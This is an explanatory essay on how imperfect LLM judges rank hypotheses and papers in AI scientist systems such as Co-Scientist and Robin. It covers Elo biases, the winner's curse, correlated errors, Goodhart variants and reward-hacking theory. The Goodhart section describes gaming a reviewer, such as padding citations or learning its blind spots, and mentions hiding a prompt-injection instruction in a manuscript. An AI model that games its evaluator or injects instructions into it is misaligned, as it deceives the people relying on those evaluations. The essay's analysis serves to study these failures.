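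In its announcement, Google DeepMind describes the tournament as drawing on principles from AlphaGo and AlphaStar, its programs for Go and the video game StarCraft II, with scientific debates in place of games. The comparison has some merit, because AlphaGo improved partly by playing against itself, without people having to assess each game, and Co-Scientist also generates its own competition.

The rules of Go determine who won, so a program that finds a strange new trick for winning has become better at Go, and playing more games provides more information about which moves win. In a hypothesis tournament, a judge picks the winner, and a hypothesis that wins through a trick that works on the judge doesn't become more likely to be true. More matches provide more information about the judge's preferences, but they can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

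AlphaGo also relied on judgement, since it used a neural network to estimate who was ahead in the middle of a game, but its developers trained that network on the results of finished games, which the rules of Go decide. Co-Scientist's tournament has no such results to ground its estimates. The nearest equivalent would be a laboratory experiment, which takes people weeks or months and happens outside the tournament.

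Checking claims against the literature partly makes up for this. It can rule out hypotheses that contradict well-established results, probably a large share of the bad ones. It helps less in choosing between two hypotheses that are both consistent with everything published so far, and that choice matters most if the aim is to discover something new.

### Position, cycles and order

LLM judges often show position bias: their choice depends partly on which option comes first in the prompt. Suppose a judge picks the first of two equally good hypotheses 60% of the time. If the software randomises the order, the bias mostly cancels out over many matches, though it makes the ratings noisier. If the software always lists the established hypothesis first, that hypothesis gets an unearned advantage of about 70 Elo points.

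Gottweis and colleagues give this bias as one of their reasons for using debates. A longer discussion may well make the model less likely to settle on whichever hypothesis it read first, but lower-ranked hypotheses get only a single comparison. If debates do help, the bias will be worst in these single comparisons, which help decide which hypotheses reach the top. One remedy would be to run each single comparison twice, with the order swapped, and count a split decision as a draw. That would double the compute for those matches, though it might still be less than a debate uses.

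Less position bias also doesn't necessarily mean better judgement. A judge that always chose the longer hypothesis would have no position bias at all.

A judge may also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, an inconsistency that is harder to fix. Huang and Zhou cite 2025 work by Xu and colleagues that found such non-transitive preferences in LLM judges. These preferences don't necessarily mean the judge is confused. It might decide each pair by the most noticeable difference, choosing A over B because A is more original, B over C because B is easier to test, and C over A because C is more plausible.

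Elo gives each hypothesis a single number, and no three numbers can represent a cycle like this, so the final ranking depends on how often each pair meets. If A meets B often and C rarely, A will probably rank first, but a different schedule could have put C first. Co-Scientist's schedule is far from random, since it chooses opponents by similarity, novelty and rank. How much this matters depends on how common cycles are among its hypotheses.

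The order of the matches also affects a hypothesis's rating. A hypothesis that plays ten new entrants, all rated 1200, and wins five times ends up at about 1185 if the wins come first and about 1215 if the losses come first. Later results count for more because each match moves the rating away from where the earlier ones left it.

Giving later matches more weight is useful for chess players, because their skill changes over the years and recent games are more informative. The text of a hypothesis in Co-Scientist doesn't change, since the Evolution agent writes new entries instead of editing old ones, so there is no such reason to give its later matches more weight. The judge's information might improve during a run, but then it would be better to replay the old matches. Google Cloud says the system runs its tasks asynchronously, so the order of matches may partly depend on which task finishes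 first. A gap of 30 points is small, corresponding to winning 54% of the time, but it could still decide which of two close hypotheses gets developed.

### Robin's tournament

A standard solution to the order problem is to calculate all the ratings together after the matches are over. Robin, an AI scientist system from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse, does this (Ghareeb et al., *Nature*). It proposes drugs for a disease and analyses the results after people have tested them.

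The preprint *Robin* (2025) specifies a Bradley–Terry–Luce model instead of Elo. Each hypothesis has a strength p, and the probability that A beats B is pA / (pA + pB). With p = 10^(R/400), this becomes Elo's formula for the expected score. Elo adjusts the ratings after every match, while a Bradley–Terry–Luce model is fitted to all the results at once. The hypothesis with five wins and five losses would therefore get the same strength regardless of their order. Cycles remain a problem because this model also gives each hypothesis only one number.

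Robin's schedule is also simpler than Co-Scientist's. It compares every pair once if there are up to 25 hypotheses, for at most 300 matches, and picks 300 pairs at random if there are more. Random pairing avoids the separate groups that pairing by similarity can create, but each hypothesis gets fewer matches as the pool grows. With 25 hypotheses, each is in 24 matches, but with 100, each would be in only six on average. A couple of odd decisions could then move a hypothesis a long way up or down the ranking.

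Robin's judge is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while OpenAI's o4-mini writes the hypotheses. Using another company's model as the judge may reduce the risk that it favours its own way of writing. That risk seems greater in Co-Scientist, where Gemini both writes and judges the hypotheses. Robin's judging criteria also come indirectly from human experts, who compared some of its drug candidates. Gemini 2.5 Pro then used their choices to write the judge's prompt.

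When the researchers repeated a comparison, the judge made the same choice 88% of the time, against 61% for human experts. This doesn't necessarily mean the judge is more accurate. The experts' 61% is not far above the 50% expected by chance, which suggests that many of the pairs were nearly tied or that the experts had little information to judge by. The judge could have been picking up on real differences that the experts missed, or reliably applying an irrelevant preference. If the repeated comparisons kept the two hypotheses in the same order, position bias would also have made the judge look more consistent.

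*Model Discovery Agent* (2026), a paper on automated experiment design, describes Robin's tournament as ranking candidates by the strength of the supporting literature. This seems a reasonable way to find a drug that is likely to work, but it may also favour heavily studied drugs and pathways, which have more papers supporting them.

Robin uses its ranking mainly to help decide which candidates people should test. According to Nature Asia's press summary of both papers, each team intends a scientist to be in the loop throughout. In Robin, an agent called Finch analyses the scientist's measurements and suggests follow-up experiments. If the judge has overrated a drug, the experiment may reveal this before Robin proposes anything further. In Co-Scientist, an overrated hypothesis can go through many rounds of matches and become the basis for other hypotheses before anyone tests it in a laboratory.

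## What theory predicts when an imperfect judge does the selecting

A judge that makes mistakes can still help a system choose better work. How much it helps depends on the size of its errors and the number of candidates, and a simple probability model can quantify both effects.

### Picking the best of many

Suppose a system writes 100 papers and keeps the one with the highest review score. Treat each score S as the paper's true quality Q plus an error E:

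S = Q + E

Assume that quality and error follow normal distributions, that they are independent, and that one paper's error says nothing about another's. Let ρ be the correlation between score and quality, so that ρ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. A paper that scores z standard deviations above the average score then has an expected quality ρz standard deviations above the average quality. For the highest-scoring of n papers, this gives:

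expected quality of the winner = ρ × κ(n)

Here κ(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.5 for ten draws, 2.5 for a hundred and 3.2 for a thousand. With ρ = 0.5, the winner among 100 papers scores about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its true quality is only about 1.25 standard deviations above average. It has roughly an 8% chance of being worse than the average paper.

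A better judge can improve the selected paper as much as a much larger search. With ρ = 0.8, the paper rated highest of ten is also expected to be about 1.25 standard deviations above average.

The raw scores exaggerate the gain even more. At ρ = 0.5, the error has three times the variance of quality, so the standard deviation of scores is twice that of quality. On a common scale, the winner scores 5 units above average but is only 1.25 units better. Gao and colleagues give the general rule: the real share of the lead is the variance of quality divided by the total variance of quality and error, which is a quarter here. Statisticians call the shortfall the winner's curse.

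Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a version of this model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. The language models proposed four rewrites at a time, and the researchers scored each one on a small set of questions and again on questions not used to pick the winner. The normal model predicted what share of the winner's lead was real to within 6 percentage points on average. When 16 questions decided the winner, that share ranged from 1% to 51% across settings.

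Those errors came from having few questions, so adding questions reduced them. Tests with 16 questions overstated the final instructions' performance by 13 to 20 percentage points, compared with 1 to 5 points for tests with 256. Adding questions wouldn't average out an LLM judge's fixed preferences in the same way.

The value of ρ also depends on what the judge is choosing between. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 chat prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, largely because both were higher for prompts whose answers were generally good. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27. Picking the top-scoring answer gave 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would give. The formula above predicts about 27%, and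 frequent ties probably account for some of the difference.

A judge tested on conference papers could lose accuracy in the same way. Suppose ρ is 0.5 across human papers, and the quality of a system's own papers has half the standard deviation because one model wrote them all. If the judge's errors stay the same size, ρ falls to about 0.28. The paper it ranks highest out of 100 would then be, on average, only 0.35 of the original standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.25 for human papers.

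Asking GPT-5 to compare two answers directly raised the recovered gain from 21% to 61% on a set of matched pairs, mainly by breaking ties. This supports using tournaments, but Landesberg found less consistent gains when the choice was among four answers, and Huang and Zhou found that direct comparison did not improve the ordering of conference papers.

### A gate for papers

Many systems need a yes-or-no decision instead of a ranking. On conference papers from 2025, the Automated Reviewer of Lu and colleagues accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, and rejected 17% of those it had accepted. Suppose a system uses this reviewer to screen 1,000 papers it has written, of which 100 deserve acceptance. At those rates, the reviewer would accept 83 of the good papers and 468 of the bad ones, so only about 15% of the 551 accepted papers would deserve it.

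The result depends heavily on what share of the pool deserves acceptance. If half the papers deserved it, 61% of those that passed would too. The same reviewer, with the same error rates, would then seem much more reliable.

Resubmission can let even more bad papers through. If the errors in each new review of the same paper are independent, a bad paper has an 89% chance of being accepted within three attempts. Requiring three acceptances instead makes a bad paper less likely to get through. If the reviewer repeats its mistakes every time, neither resubmission nor requiring three acceptances changes the odds.

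| Rule | Papers that pass | Passing papers that deserve it |
|---|---|---|
| One review | 55% | 15% |
| Up to three attempts, independent errors | 90% | 11% |
| Three acceptances required, independent errors | 18% | 31% |
| Either of the three-review rules, identical errors | 55% | 15% |

The Automated Reviewer is probably closer to the last row, at least for repeated runs of the same model on the same text. Its error rates are for five reviews combined with a meta-review, so they already include the easy gains from averaging. A revised paper is different, because the revision may fix the fault or only remove the sentence that revealed it.

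A system could also discard each rejected paper and write a new one until something passes. With these error rates, it would need fewer than two papers on average, and the one that passed would still have only a 15% chance of being good. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes this argument about programs that a model rewrites until they pass a set of tests. More attempts cannot lower the chance that a wrong program passes, so accuracy has a ceiling however much computing is used. When wrong answers were penalized, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

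### When judges share errors

Adding judges helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten LLM judges. If m judges have equally large errors with correlation r, their average is as accurate as that of m / (1 + (m − 1)r) independent judges. Ten judges with r = 0.21 are therefore about as accurate as three and a half independent ones, and adding more at the same correlation would never make them as accurate as five.

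A majority vote can even be less reliable than a single judge. If a certain kind of false claim fools each judge 60% of the time, a majority of three judges will accept it 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven about 75%. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding judges with the same blind spots makes a wrong answer more likely to get through.

It is less clear how much a judge from another company would help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make more similar errors when they share a developer or architecture, and when they are more accurate. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that judges' errors were about as correlated across providers as within the same provider. The second result is probably more relevant here because it concerns judging preferences, while the first comes mainly from multiple-choice questions. *Decision Models vs.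 LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between LLM judges and a different kind of judging model. Robin's use of Claude to judge hypotheses from an OpenAI model may therefore offer less protection than it seems to.

Blind spots that the judge shares with the author are a bigger problem. Suppose an author model makes 100 faults in a batch of papers and then notices and fixes 80. A judge that notices 80% of faults independently of the author would catch 16 of the remaining 20, while a judge that misses exactly the same faults as the author would catch none. Real judges will fall somewhere in between, since reading a finished paper is a different task from writing one and the judge may notice things the author missed.

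A judge's agreement with human decisions on human papers may not carry over to generated papers, both because generated papers are polished and because the judge may share the author model's blind spots. Human authors make different mistakes, which a model may be good at noticing. The judge's error rates may also change as the author model improves. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that stronger models' wrong outputs pass fixed checks more often, and recommends remeasuring a judge's errors whenever the generator changes.

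### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

In the regressional form, selecting for a high score also selects for lucky errors, as in the example with 100 papers. If a system keeps the best of fifty training runs, part of the winner's lead will come from a lucky random seed. Every inexact measure has this problem, but it is predictable. *Embedded Agency* (2019), which covers the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, suggests correcting for it with Bayesian statistics, which in practice means discounting the winning score by the expected error. If all the candidates' scores are equally noisy, the same candidate still wins, but people will expect less of it.

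In the extremal form, strong selection finds unusual candidates for which the relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Among human papers, those with more ablation experiments may be better on average. A system searching for the highest score could produce a paper with eighty trivial ablations, and such papers barely existed when people tested the judge. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate because the change can be abrupt. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a theoretical case in which a model is accurate and well calibrated on past data, yet the option it rates highest achieves nothing.

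In the causal form, a system changes something that correlates with quality without improving quality. Good papers often cite recent work because their authors know the field. If a reviewer rewards recent citations, a system can add forty of them during revision and raise its score without learning anything from them.

The adversarial form requires an agent that exploits the measure for its own goals. For example, a researcher who wants a publication might hide an instruction to the reviewing model in the manuscript, a form of prompt injection. A model trained to get papers accepted could have a similar effect if it learned which faults the reviewer misses.

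These forms can occur together, but they need different remedies. Averaging several independent reviews reduces the regressional effect but does little about citations that every reviewer rewards.

Heavy selection can be wasteful or harmful, depending on how often the judge makes very large errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak if over-optimising a measure is useless for the true goal and strong if it is harmful, and prove that the difference depends on the tail of the error distribution.

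For instance, ρ might still be 0.5 for ordinary papers, while one paper in a thousand has a hidden bug that makes its results look spectacular. Such a paper is of average quality but always beats the ordinary ones. The winner's expected quality is then about 0.76 standard deviations above average for the best of ten, 1.13 for the best of a hundred and only 0.60 for the best of a thousand. The largest search does worst because it has a 63% chance of containing a bugged paper. The decline would be steeper if a bug also made the paper less valuable, as it normally would.

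### What makes a proxy hackable

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy would be safe to optimise in any way at all. They compare policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Write J₁ for the true value of a policy and J₂ for its proxy value. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In their example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and cleaning each room is equally valuable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it scores cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom equally is incomplete but unhackable. It never scores a less valuable set of rooms above a more valuable one, though it sometimes gives them the same score.

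That kind of simplification is no longer harmless once the robot can act at random with any probabilities. If the proxy and the true goal trade off two outcomes at even slightly different rates, they will rank some pair of random policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all such policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true goal does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. For a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist, but there is no guarantee that a given judge is one of them.

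By this standard, practically every LLM judge is hackable. Under the normal model, a judge with ρ = 0.5 puts a third of all pairs of papers in the wrong order, yet using it to pick the best of 100 still gains 1.25 standard deviations in quality. Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict and that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. One reason is that many of the reversals involve excellent behaviour with a low score, which an optimiser is unlikely to find.

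*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition of reward hacking. It assumes a base policy, such as the system's ordinary behaviour, under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy makes the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. A disappointing winner therefore isn't a case of hacking as long as it is better than the system's typical paper.

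### The over-optimisation curves

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as optimisation continues. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its preferences between pairs of answers, then optimised a language model's answers against each proxy and scored them with the gold model.

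They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n selection the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.9 for the best of 100. The gold reward followed two curves:

- Best-of-n selection: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

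The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. In both cases the gold reward rises, peaks and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. For best-of-n, the gain in gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Because d grows slowly with n, reaching zero takes a much larger search than reaching the peak. If the gain peaked at the best of 100, for example, it would reach zero at the best of about five million.

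The first term agrees with the simple model. For large n, κ(n) is close to √(2 log n) and d is close to √(log n), so ρκ(n) is roughly 1.4ρd, a straight line in d. The normal model has no loss term, because with normal errors alone, a higher proxy score would always mean a higher expected true reward. The observed decline must therefore have another cause. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to extremal effects.

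Larger proxy models and more training data made the optimisation safer. The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and the formula correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Under some simplifying assumptions, training a fresh proxy k times during reinforcement learning would add βd log k to the final reward. This would reduce the extremal loss but not the regressional loss.

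*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found similar curves when it fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The problem therefore persists without an explicit score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller, where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. If log M is the limit, doubling the gain would mean raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. Experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons fitted the square-root-of-log pattern well.

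These curves don't establish a safe value of n for an AI scientist system. The gold model was itself a language model, and its agreement with the proxies may differ from a reviewer's agreement with the truth about an experiment. The 2022 models were also too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

### The case for using an imperfect judge

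Selecting from a small pool gives most of the benefit of selection. Under the normal model, the best of ten papers gives about 60% of the gain from the best of a hundred. A smaller pool also makes it less likely that a rare, large error by the judge decides which paper is chosen. A system that selects from small pools a few times, with an outside check between rounds, can therefore gain a good deal from a judge that would be dangerous to optimise heavily.

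Checking can also be easier than producing. A person may be able to follow a proof they could never have found, and a model may spot a data leak in code that it wouldn't have written correctly. The advantage is largest when software does the checking. Ding and colleagues give the example of AlphaTensor, which searches for faster ways to multiply matrices and accepts only algebraically valid solutions.

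The advantage shrinks when a model has to rely on its own judgement. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), repeated sampling nearly always produced a correct answer somewhere, but majority voting and reward models stopped getting better at picking it out before the number of samples reached 100. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) found that some solutions passed the automatic check but failed a manual one, no matter how many samples the system drew, and that this happened more often on harder problems. New research is hard, and many of its claims can't be checked against a known answer. Newer models are probably better judges than those in these two studies, but they also write papers whose faults are harder to find.

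Human review is noisy too. In the comparison that Lu and colleagues use, human reviewers had a false positive rate of 17% and a false negative rate of 52%. At these rates, they would accept about 20% of the same 1,000 papers, and 24% of those accepted would deserve it. That share is higher than the automated gate's 15% but still low, and the human reviewers would reject more than half of the good papers. The two sets of error rates give the same balanced accuracy, so the Automated Reviewer might come close to the human figures with a stricter cut-off.

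A paper that gets past one human reviewer will later be read by people with different training and blind spots, a protection that these rates don't measure. An AI scientist system that uses the same model as judge at every stage gets much less of this protection, even if the model is as accurate as any single human reviewer.

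## How well the scores agree with human judgement

Nobody can observe the quality of research directly, so researchers usually use human verdicts as a proxy and check whether the model agrees with them. Most of these studies use human-written papers, because some conferences publish thousands of human reviews to compare against.

### The Automated Reviewer and conference decisions

Lu and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer on two sets of papers submitted to ICLR. The first had 1,000 papers from 2017 to 2024, whose acceptance decisions the model could have seen in training. The second had papers from 2025, after the model's training data ended.

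The human benchmark comes from the NeurIPS 2021 consistency experiment, in which the conference randomly picked about 10% of its submissions and sent each one to two independent committees. Treating one committee's decisions as correct gives error rates for the other.

| | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 69% | 66% | 66% |
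| False positive rate | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| False negative rate | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy | 65% | 63% | 73% |
| F1 score | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.49 |

The false positive rate is the share of rejected papers that the reviewer would have accepted, and the false negative rate is the share of accepted papers that it would have rejected. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers and the share of rejected papers that it classifies correctly. For 2025, the Automated Reviewer correctly classified about 83% of the accepted papers and 48% of the rejected ones, a balanced accuracy of about 66%. Random guessing or accepting every paper would give 50%.

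The automated reviewer is much more lenient than the human committee, although their balanced accuracy is the same on the 2025 papers. At these error rates it would accept about 66% of the 2025 sample, while the conference accepted 44%. The human committee's high false negative rate doesn't mean it was unusually strict, since the two committees accepted similar shares. When a conference accepts fewer than a third of its submissions, two committees that disagree about borderline papers will each reject many papers that the other accepts.

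Humans seem to do better on plain accuracy, but accuracy depends heavily on how many papers the conference rejected. Rejecting every paper in the older ICLR sample would have been right 65% of the time, the same accuracy as the Automated Reviewer's. The human figures imply that doing the same at NeurIPS would have been right about 71% of the time, so the committee's 73% isn't impressive either.

The Automated Reviewer has a higher F1 score than human reviewers, and Lu and colleagues report that the difference is statistically significant. F1 combines the share of a reviewer's acceptances that were correct with the share of good papers it accepted. It gives no credit for correct rejections, so it favours lenient reviewers, and it rises with the share of good papers in the pool. Accepting every paper in the 2025 sample would give an F1 of 0.61, not far below the Automated Reviewer's 0.67. A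 committee with the NeurIPS error rates would have scored about 0.57 on that sample instead of 0.49.

The human figure comes from different papers at a different conference, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not exact. They had little choice, because ICLR was the only main machine-learning conference that released all its decisions, and NeurIPS 2021 was the only modern experiment of its kind. If the ICLR sample contained more clear-cut papers, the Automated Reviewer had the easier task. But it saw only the manuscript, while a committee can also discuss a paper and read the authors' replies.

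The automated reviewer's balanced accuracy was three points lower on papers from after the training cut-off. This drop is within the margin of error, but some of the earlier accuracy may reflect training data the model had memorised. It is reasonable to claim that the reviewer matches conference decisions about as well as a second committee would, but this is a weak standard, because a second committee would have rejected half of the papers the first one accepted.

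### Comparisons on the same papers

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) compared models and people on the same 1,963 submissions to ICLR 2025. The best setup, built on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, matched 81.8% of the accept-or-reject decisions, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer.

These figures look much better than the Automated Reviewer's, probably in part because the papers were easier to tell apart. The team included every paper that ICLR had chosen for a talk or a spotlight, but only a sample of the ordinary acceptances. Talks and spotlights made up two thirds of the accepted papers in the test, compared with 16% at the conference. The human reviewers also had an advantage, because their own scores had helped decide which papers the conference accepted.

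With the same model, changing the reviewer's instructions made a large difference. A reviewer prompted to be permissive was right 46.8% of the time, and one prompted to think like a theorist was right 71.9% of the time. A majority vote of all the personas reached 75.1%, and a meta-review that also checked the reviewers' factual claims reached 81.8%. In the 2024 tests of The AI Scientist, combining five reviews from one prompt had barely helped. Reviewers with different outlooks probably make more varied mistakes, so a vote can correct more of them.

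Finer distinctions were harder. When sorting papers into five categories, from desk rejection to a talk, the best setup got 52.5% right, compared with 37.6% for the average human reviewer, but nearly all the personas had trouble telling talks from spotlights. This is a weakness for any system meant to pick out its few best papers, because most of its candidates may already be good enough that an accept-or-reject decision doesn't help.

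A fairer human benchmark compares each reviewer's score with the average of the paper's other reviewers, so that no score is compared with an average that includes it. Huang and Zhou did this for ICLR 2025 and found a rank correlation of 0.445. The best of their automated methods reached 0.204 on the full set of 11,513 submissions. Because human averages are noisy, Huang and Zhou estimate that even a perfect predictor would reach only about 0.82. A stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, reading the full paper instead of the title and abstract, might come closer to the human figure.

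### Co-Scientist's ratings on questions and hypotheses

Co-Scientist's hypotheses have no conference decisions to compare its Elo ratings with, so Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, tested the ratings on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics with known answers. They gave Co-Scientist each question as a research goal and had it generate and rank responses. Higher-rated responses were more often correct, and the top-rated response was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

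The upward trend is better evidence about the judge than the 78.4% figure, which also depends on how good the responses were. If three quarters of the responses were correct, picking one at random would already give 75%.

Each GPQA question has one right answer, and a wrong response usually contains a mistake that a knowledgeable reader could find, such as a misremembered fact or a faulty calculation. The test therefore suggests that the judge can recognise some errors of knowledge and reasoning, which is also useful for assessing hypotheses. But no GPQA question requires an experiment to settle it, so a judge could do well on the test and still be unable to tell which of two sound hypotheses is true.

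The team also asked experts to rank Co-Scientist's output against that of three other AI models for 11 research goals. The experts gave it an average rank of 2.36 out of 4, where 1 is best, and rated its novelty at 3.64 out of 5 and its impact at 3.09. Co-Scientist did best on all three measures, in line with its lead in the Elo ratings.

The lead in rank is tiny. Random ranking would give each system an expected rank of 2.5, and the other three must have averaged about 2.55 if there were no ties. With one ranking per goal, chance alone would typically give the best-ranked of four equally good systems an average of about 2.1, so the experts as a group had no clear favourite. The result is consistent with a small real advantage or none, and 11 goals are too few to tell which. Gottweis and colleagues caution that the evaluation was small and that Elo may favour attributes that scientists don't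 value.

### Separate scores or pairwise comparisons

Researchers still disagree about whether a model judges better by scoring each item alone or by comparing items in pairs. Huang and Zhou's tournament ranked papers no better than direct ratings did, and their accept-or-reject results illustrate how a tournament can appear to judge better when it doesn't.

In the first comparison, any score of 6 or more counted as an acceptance. On the sample of 232 papers, direct rating rejected only 4.3% of those that human reviewers had scored below 6, while the Elo tournament rejected 66.4%. Direct rating was right 42.2% of the time and the tournament 64.2%. The tournament therefore looked far better, although rejecting every paper would have been right 60.3% of the time.

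Most of this difference comes from where the scores fall on the scale. GPT-4o-mini's direct ratings were on average 2.13 points higher than the human scores, so nearly every paper passed the threshold. Elo ratings have no natural connection to a ten-point scale, so Huang and Zhou set the lowest rating to 1 and the highest to 10, which automatically put many papers below 6.

Pairwise judging lost its advantage once each method used a cut-off that rejected 59.5%, the true rejection rate for the full set. Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) rose from 0.004 to 0.112 for direct rating, slightly but measurably above the 0.079 for pairwise judging with Elo.

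Even the better figure is poor, given that a single human reviewer reached a kappa of 0.341 against the others and no automated method was right more often than a rule that rejects every paper. The recalibration also requires knowing the true rejection rate. A conference can estimate this from previous years, but an AI scientist system has no such history for its own papers.

Direct rating also did better than a tournament when both used the same number of model calls. In the smaller sample, averaging five direct ratings of each paper raised the correlation with human scores from 0.396 to 0.482, while the tournament reached 0.410. Averaging also breaks many of the ties that make it hard to pick winners from single ratings.

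Other studies support pairwise comparison. Huang and Zhou cite 2025 work by Zhang and colleagues, who found that pairwise judging selected more highly cited papers than absolute scoring. Most of the absolute scores in that study were 6 or 7, so many papers tied, and averaging several ratings might have narrowed the gap. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) chose pairwise judging for their evaluation in *Distill, Debate, Discover* because two 2024 studies found that language models agreed more closely with people when they compared outputs than when they scored them separately.

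Huang and Zhou's citation data also give the tournament some support. Among 126 papers with enough data, later citations correlated at 0.308 with Elo ratings, 0.238 with direct ratings and 0.568 with human scores. But among the papers ICLR accepted, neither Elo nor direct ratings correlated significantly with citations. The two methods could help separate likely acceptances from likely rejections, but not find the most influential papers among the good ones.

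One variant, in which the model scored five papers together in one prompt, did better. Its scores had a correlation of 0.380 with citations and still predicted them after the researchers controlled for human scores. Seeing several papers at once may give the model a useful standard of comparison without a tournament. The sample is small, though, and Huang and Zhou present the result as a lead to follow up.

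*LigBench* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement figures. The team reduced published papers to structured summaries of their ideas and had models pick the better idea in each of 269 pairs on similar topics. GPT-5 agreed with the reviewers' overall ratings on 82.0% of the pairs, and most of its errors involved papers with nearly equal scores. GPT-4o agreed on only 54.9% with the same procedure, so pairwise comparison alone doesn't make a model a good judge. The team reported no test in which the models scored each idea separately, so the study doesn't show whether pairwise comparison works better than separate scoring.

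Some of GPT-5's accuracy may come from memory, since the papers date from 2024 and 2025 and their reviews are public. But memory is unlikely to explain all of it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, did no better than chance at first but reached 71.4% after training on 15,000 other pairs, so it must have learned some general patterns in what reviewers like.

The choice of judge model may matter more than the format. In Huang and Zhou's tests, no format worked well with all three models, and the best format differed from model to model. Designers who want a tournament to break ties should first check whether averaging a few direct scores would break them.

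### Expert votes on research ideas

A system that steers its search has to judge ideas before anyone has tried them. In *Ideation Arena*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected over 6,000 votes from 105 computer science researchers on ideas written by AI. Each AI system read the titles and abstracts of the works a real paper cited, then proposed a new method. Experts in the topic compared two anonymous proposals and chose the better one or called a tie.

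The team then asked 14 language models to predict the votes. The best judge, Gemini 3 Pro, agreed with the experts 72.56% of the time on overall quality, counting ties as half. Most of the others scored in the low to mid 60s, and random guessing would have given about 51%. Under the normal model, 72.56% agreement corresponds to a correlation of about 0.65 with the experts' preferences.

Agreement was lowest on feasibility, where the best judge reached 64.56% and only three exceeded 60%. This is a serious weakness when scores are used to steer idea generation, because a fluent model is likely to produce ideas that merely sound feasible.

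Models that generated good ideas were not necessarily good at judging them. Experts liked GPT-5.1's ideas best, but as a judge it agreed with them only 64.3% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro ranked tenth for its ideas but first as a judge. Using the best idea generator as the judge too may therefore make the judgements less accurate.

When more than one expert judged the same pair, they agreed 56.8% of the time, less often than the best model agreed with them. The two percentages may handle ties differently, so this doesn't show that the model judges better than a second expert would. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was about 0.6 for the experts, which suggests a moderate consensus. Because the experts disagreed with one another, no judge could match all of their votes.

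Wang and colleagues found similar agreement in a smaller test. Several PhD-level AI researchers compared 100 pairs of ideas, and the model agreed with them on 71% of the pairs for overall quality, 73% for soundness and 79% for contribution. With only 100 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about eight or nine percentage points.

Ma and colleagues tested two newer judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on proposals from their own system and three others. Two researchers ranked the proposals for ten topics they knew well. The judges gave the same verdict as a researcher in 63.7% to 65.0% of comparisons, while the two researchers agreed with each other in 44.0%. Most disagreements arose because one side called a tie. The model and the researcher preferred opposite proposals in at most 10% of cases.

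These figures probably overstate how well the judges agree with humans. Every comparison involved the team's own system, which the humans and both models rated highest overall. A judge that had only learned to prefer that kind of proposal would also have agreed with the humans much of the time. The study also used only ten topics and two annotators, so chance could have affected the figures considerably.

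### What agreement cannot show

A model's scores can agree with human scores because both contain the same mistakes. Suppose human scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value of a paper, and a model's scores have a correlation of 0.5 with the human scores. The model's correlation with true value could then be anything from −0.5 to 1. If the model tracks value only by imitating people, the correlation is 0.25. It would be higher if the model also detected real faults that people miss, and lower if the agreement came mostly from shared mistakes. Measuring the agreement more precisely wouldn't narrow this range much.

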